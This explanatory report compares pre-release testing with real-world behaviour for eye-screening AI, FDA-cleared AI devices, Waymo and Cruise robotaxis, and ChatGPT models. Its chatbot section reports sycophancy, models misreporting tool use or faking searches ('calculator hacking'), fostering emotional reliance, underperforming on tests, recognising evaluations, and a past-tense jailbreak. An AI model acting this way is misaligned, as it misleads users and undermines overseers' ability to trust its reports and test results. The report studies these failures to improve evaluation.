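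The software could not grade 32.5% of images from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age. A hospital with older patients should therefore expect more referrals than average. The study also dropped images on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, and nobody knows how many of the 596 images they could not grade showed serious disease. Both gaps probably make the software look more accurate than it would be across all patients.

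The Thai figures are harder to adjust because the study excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed at all, and its abstract does not break down referrals by reason. It reports 2,412 referrals (31.5% of patients) for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

### Patients who never reach a specialist

A referral protects a patient's sight only if treatment follows. Brant and colleagues estimate that the Indian programme has referred at least 22,200 patients with severe or proliferative disease since 2019, but they don't report how many saw a specialist.

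Whether patients attend their specialist appointments could matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have severe disease. If software flags 97 of them and 60% of those attend, about 58 reach a specialist. If less accurate software flags only 90 but 80% of those attend, 72 reach a specialist.

An immediate result might well improve attendance, because the nurse can explain it and arrange the referral in person. Yuan and Lee's commentary on the Thai study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), called this advantage "implied but unproven" and warned that specialist care might not be available for the extra patients. *Cost utility analysis of deep learning and trained human graders*, a modelling study based on Thailand, cites later findings suggesting that patients do comply better with referrals after AI screening. It estimates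 a net benefit of about $24 per patient in its main scenario, and $20 to $50 when it allows for better compliance. These figures are forecasts of costs and health, and neither accuracy study measured how many patients kept their sight.

### How common is weak evidence before authorisation?

Google's system has been tested more thoroughly than most medical AI. Brant and colleagues believe theirs is the first large study of an authorised eye-screening AI after deployment. Many other products reach the market with much less public evidence.

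The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI-enabled devices through its 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

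| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled by August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

44% of the devices had no study or no public information about one. Tests of whether patients do better are far rarer, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

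Manufacturers can run a prospective test before authorisation. The first eye-screening AI that FDA cleared, in 2018, had been tested in a trial of 900 primary care patients, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. These figures are lower than Google's laboratory results, but they come from the setting where doctors planned to use the device.

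### Recalls and missing validation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for signs that weak evidence leads to problems later. They matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier research found for all 510(k) devices.

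After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

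The link is a reasonable basis for watching unvalidated devices more closely, but it doesn't show that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls. Devices that combine software with hardware have more ways to fail, and Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of them had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other factors, the link became much weaker. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates were uncertain enough that there may be no real difference.

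Neither analysis adjusted for how widely hospitals used each device. A popular product has more users who can notice a fault, which may partly explain why public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Large companies may also have better systems for collecting complaints. A device that few people use, or whose results nobody checks, could be unsafe and never be recalled.

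Validation status is also an imperfect measure of how well a manufacturer tested its device. Lee and colleagues determined it from public FDA summaries, so a company may have done a study that the summary leaves out. They also could not count software fixes that manufacturers did not label as recalls.

Recalls catch some problems with how people use a device. Ren and colleagues found reports of such problems for 31 devices, 12 of which had been recalled. But the Thai clinics' difficulties would probably not have led to a recall, because the software was working as designed when it rejected their images.

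## Robotaxis from test fleet to city service

Google could measure how often its software missed serious eye disease because a few in every hundred patients had it. Fatal crashes are much rarer. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a developer could run a test fleet for years without a death and still not know whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

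The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. It uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, with each mile as one trial, the distance is 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover about 22 million miles a year and need twelve and a half years to complete the test for deaths. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could complete the equivalent test for injuries (3.9 million miles without one) in about two months.

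A safe car could easily fail the test for deaths, which requires driving 275 million miles without one. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of passing. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%. After a single death, the distance required rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Simulation is one alternative. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method needs far fewer miles than test driving, but it covers only crashes that people have already had, and a self-driving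 car can also make mistakes that a human driver would not.

### Updates and new cities

The RAND calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Robotaxi companies constantly change both.

Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles without a death, but only 10 million of them with its current software. If the older miles count in full, the upper bound on the death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human rate. If they don't count at all, the bound is 30 per 100 million. The right figure is somewhere in between and depends on what the update changed, which can't be determined from the mileage total.

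Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is very close to RAND's figure but doesn't amount to passing the test. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Its total also combines years of software and hardware versions. Waymo says it pools them because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to analyse, and because recent miles dominate the total now that the fleet has grown. Pooling is a sensible way to estimate how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but Waymo relies on a safety case and tests of each candidate version to assess the safety of the next release.

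A new city raises a similar problem, because the roads, weather and habits of other drivers differ. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix but only 8.6 million in Atlanta, where it had no crashes with serious injuries. Human drivers in Atlanta would average about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's record in Atlanta is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the case for its safety there depends on how closely Atlanta resembles the other cities.

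### Cruise and the collision of October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, started its robotaxi service in San Francisco in 2022. It needed permits from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. By then residents and officials had complained about stranded cars, erratic driving and interference with emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive.

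Cruise had also published a comparison of its first million driverless miles with human driving, and reported fewer collisions. A million miles provides some evidence about minor collisions but almost none about fatal ones, because a million miles without a death is compatible with a rate of 300 deaths per 100 million miles.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

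Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reviewed the car's data second by second. Before the first impact, the software had detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the software then failed to locate her, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. It classified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

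Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, since a car that stops in traffic may cause a second crash, but this car had a person under it and should have stayed still. Ordinary driving barely tests this decision, because a car makes it only after a collision. Cruise may have had millions of miles of evidence about avoiding pedestrians, but it had very few real examples of what its software did after hitting one.

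In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and updated the software. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that without the update a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a test fleet driving 5 million miles would have had a 5% to 39% chance of having one. A longer test might have caught the fault, but staging collisions with a pedestrian dummy would probably have been a much cheaper way to find it.

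Stanford CIS (2024) objects that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version of its analysis is heavily redacted. The main sequence of errors is consistent with Cruise's own analysis, but outsiders can't check the details.

### Cruise's failure to disclose

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the agency's stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the collision, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. The utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit.

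Electrek (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that Cruise staff tried to show regulators a full 45-second video but a poor internet connection cut it short. Staff did not then describe the missing part. According to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, the firm called it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a video relieved Cruise of the duty to explain what had happened.

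SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception. That conclusion now looks too lenient, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

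A software update could correct how the car classified a collision but not fix the company's reporting. Regulators learn about rare failures mostly from companies, so an incomplete report of one crash makes the rest of that company's safety record less credible.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's own researchers wrote its most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The largest reduction was 96% (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

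The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers excluded freeways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raised the number of human injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles. The table shows the crash counts that Waymo's published percentages imply. The intervals are approximate and leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

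| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

This evidence has become much stronger as the mileage has grown. Waymo's first comparison of this kind covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes, about the same reduction as now. But at today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of none could easily have been luck. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had 58 at the benchmark rate, and chance is not a credible explanation for that difference. The count of 3 could still rise a little because Waymo doesn't count a crash in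 this category until it obtains the police report.

Outside researchers also find fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 reportable Waymo crashes and has an interval of roughly 59% to 75%.

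### Objections to the comparisons

Critics have questioned the choice of roads because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The adjusted benchmark addresses much of this criticism by comparing Waymo with people who drive in the same districts. But Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes much driving in snow, so the figures can't reliably predict how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

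Differences in reporting are harder to deal with. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't report theirs. Waymo's injury benchmark therefore includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that go unreported. That is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. The advantage would disappear only if the benchmark overstated the human rate more than fivefold.

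Reporting matters much more in comparisons between cities.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's figure for injury crashes | IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |

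Waymo's best result and IIHS's second-worst are both for San Francisco. The two results cover different kinds of crash over different periods, but the human benchmark probably explains part of the gap. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that standards for reporting crashes to the police may be inconsistent. If police in one city record few minor crashes, its human drivers will look safer than they are. The Austin figure comes from a small sample because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024.

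IIHS researchers also had to judge which crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. They selected only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies. A stricter or looser standard would change the result.

Waymo employees wrote the main studies, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Peer review helps, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the analysis. IIHS's agreement on the overall direction is better evidence, but IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules require companies to report only crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this dependence by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. Its results point the same way as the mileage studies, but it can't estimate how often the cars crash.

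Others object that the average human driver is too easy a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo's cars with recent models that have modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Nobody has a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

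These objections affect the size of Waymo's advantage, especially in comparisons between cities, where the effect is large, but they don't come close to eliminating it overall. A more important limitation is that crash rates include only crashes.

### School buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and after that the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it.

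Two features that had worked acceptably began to interact badly after Waymo updated one of them across its whole fleet. The fault appeared only with that release, so the tens of millions of miles driven on earlier versions gave no warning of it.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

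The Austin school district counted 19 violations. Its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo gave assurances about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, but that can't explain later cases.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The software had been right to stop, and the remote assistant made the mistake, so a fix to the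 software's predictions would not have prevented it.

In November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the company said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

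NHTSA's finding shows that the fix did not end the violations, but the fix may still have reduced them. If 4 incidents happened in the two months before the fix and 6 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 2 to 0.6, even though most incidents came afterwards. To measure any improvement, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. The absence of citations is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it, and cars meet fewer school buses in summer, when schools close.

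None of these violations worsened Waymo's crash figures, because no collision occurred. In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account to NHTSA (2026), the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries. A company's cars can crash far less often than human drivers and still have a fault that puts children at risk. Regulators therefore need counts of specific violations as well as crash rates.

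### Freeways

Waymo's move onto freeways shows that safety evidence from one kind of road may be of little use on another. In July 2026 the company recalled its software because cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

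In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling intersections where people direct traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still developing a remedy.

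The 82% reduction in injury crashes was measured only on surface streets, so it can't show whether the ban was justified. Waymo plans to analyse freeways separately once it has driven enough miles on them, but it can't drive those miles in California while the ban lasts.

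## Chatbot safety tests and behaviour after release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time. By comparison, the release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses went to about 3,000 vehicles.

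### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

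Before release, automated tests generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

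OpenAI had to weigh good measurements against a few testers' unease, and it went ahead. It later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to cause the problem. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. As with the FCS network and Waymo's two interacting features, testing the parts separately couldn't show how they would behave together.

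The trial with ordinary users had a more basic weakness. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the fault could raise the score. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. The trial also measured users' approval, which was much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded, so it was hardly an independent check.

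OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to invite some users to try early versions. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of this fault, but the rule about testers' judgement should be more useful against the next unexpected one. That rule will work only if managers accept delays over concerns that nobody can yet measure.

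### Three limits of testing before release

The GPT-4o episode fits a wider pattern. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), whose advisers were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. It gives three main reasons for the gap.

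1. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, don't measure the ability they claim to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right answer through a shortcut. Models can also do worse in a test than elsewhere, so a low score for a dangerous skill isn't fully reassuring either.
2. Benchmark scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.
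3. Testers cannot anticipate every way in which a general-purpose model may fail. Researchers have got around safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

The language of the test can matter as much as its content. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched medical questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. Five small models that can run without an internet connection averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading commercial model scored 2.00 and 1.75.

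The study covered only 128 answers, and the two graders often disagreed about which were harmful. But the drop was large, and an English test would have missed it. Gabriel and colleagues call a safety claim based on such a test inapplicable rather than false.

### How deployment simulation works

Developers can reduce the mismatch between tests and real use by testing a new model on conversations people have actually had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's five-step method for doing this.

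1. Sample real conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove identifying details.
2. Replace the reply. They discard the old model's answer and everything after it, and the new model writes its own answer.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
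4. Grade the answers. A language model with fixed instructions checks each answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. Check the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's answers to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asks for the latest train times. The old model looked them up, but the new one invents a timetable and presents it as the result of an online search. The grader would label this answer as lying about tools. If the grader found 20 such answers among 100,000, the forecast would be 20 per 100,000.

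The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used conversations from each release to forecast behaviour in the next, giving three sets of forecasts. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as made-up facts. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

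The method could have revealed GPT-4o's flattery before release, since the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, but only if it had been recognised as a fault during the audit. The method also simulates only one answer at a time, with the earlier answers in the conversation coming from the old model. Flattery that builds up over a long conversation could therefore look milder than it would in real use. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

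### Forecasts compared with real use

The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, that makes 27 cases in which both methods could forecast whether a problem would become more or less common.

| Cases counted | Deployment simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
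|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The 92% figure requires hindsight, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change by that much. It also rests on only 13 cases. In five of them, only the simulation was correct, and three of those five concerned extremism. Neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts on extremism, so those prompts couldn't indicate a direction. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 correct out of 10, against 7 for the hard prompts. The evidence favours the simulation, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

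OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts with the actual rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where forecasting 2 instead of 4 counts as the same error as forecasting 200 instead of 400. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

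However, a high correlation is easy to achieve when some problems are far more common than others, because any forecast that ranks the common problems above the rare ones will correlate well. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 150 times as often as it mentioned being in a test. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

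### The no-change forecast and calculator hacking

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers predicted that their simulation would beat this no-change assumption, but it didn't. It did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage). The table gives five examples, in cases per 100,000 answers.

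| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's rate, used as the no-change forecast | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which the no-change assumption could not do. But the score weights common problems heavily, and a poor forecast for made-up facts cancelled out this success. Neither method predicted the rise in emotional reliance, in which a model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself.

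Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so it was hard to predict them more accurately than by assuming no change. The simulation was closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 problems whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for three of the other nine. The simulation may still be useful to a developer who wants warning of large changes, but it will also predict some changes that don't happen.

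The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, with one answer graded in each. The no-change assumption would have forecast 11, and the real rate was 35.2.

The forecast also got the direction of change wrong, predicting that calculator hacking would fall by about 85% when it more than tripled. This behaviour does little harm, but the same mistake about a dangerous one could lead a developer to believe it had nearly solved a problem that was getting worse. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

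The audit for new problems did better. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it in a later simulation of that release. The researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour from these releases, so the audit's record consists of one fairly common problem.

Another weakness is that OpenAI finished its main GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, too late to inform a launch decision. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the main set on 20 April, the day before it looked at the results, so the main forecasts were still blind. The 6 March forecasts did not beat the no-change assumption either, and their advantage over the hard prompts could have been chance (p = 0.13).

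The simulation outperformed the hard prompts in the final analysis (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected mistakes in the data after seeing the results. They published the whole history, including corrections that made their own method look worse.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real service, or because people's conversations have changed. The researchers separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 twice, once on old conversations from GPT-5.2 and once on GPT-5.4's own. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

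forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

The ratio of the simulated rate on old conversations to the simulated rate on new ones measures the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and test environment stay the same. The ratio of the simulated rate on new conversations to the real rate measures the effect of the test environment, since the model and conversations stay the same. If the two ratios were 2 and 0.5, the errors would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

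The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test answers and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a test environment more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released only months apart. If a new model could do much more, or came with a new tool, people would ask it for different things, and forecasts based on old conversations would be less accurate. The rate of a typical problem also varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI's own adjustments during a release may explain part of this. If they don't, using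 only the most recent conversations should improve the forecasts.

OpenAI says the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so developers still need targeted tests for rare but severe failures.

### Agents that use tools

Simulation is hardest for agents, models that carry out tasks by running code, editing files or searching the web. An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so to replay an old task exactly, the researchers would need the files and web pages as they were at the time. They can't let an unreleased model work on live systems because it might delete something important or leak private data, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to prevent. A task can also involve hundreds of tool calls, so one unrealistic response early on may send the agent in the wrong direction for the rest of the task.

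OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. The second model had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

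That is a large improvement, but GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and acted as the judge, so it may have missed flaws that another model or a person would notice. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in the staff's real work. This result is more useful, and it suggests that the environment is realistic enough for coding tasks where OpenAI has the complete code. It is weaker evidence about agents that book travel or manage email, because much of what matters in those tasks is on other companies' systems.

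### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection, could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with volunteers who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write the last answer in about 100,000 of these conversations.

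The forecasts were more accurate than the age of the WildChat data would suggest. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models misbehaved less, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 in either direction.

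WildChat was a poor guide to agents' behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the rest. This is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although some kinds, such as concealed uncertainty, became much harder to measure.

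A public collection also lets outsiders compare companies. The researchers tested 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to look for any misbehaviour. Their ranking was almost identical to the one from Anthropic's automated testing tool for the 11 models that both covered. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may be measuring general quality rather than serious risks, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

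Outsiders can carry out most of the method with WildChat, but they need the developer's help to check their forecasts against real use. OpenAI has published that check for its own models. Until other companies do the same, nobody outside them will know how well forecasts based on WildChat match the behaviour of their models.

### Can models recognise a test?

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness in ordinary tests and in real use. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for any thoughts about how people might grade or supervise it, and for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

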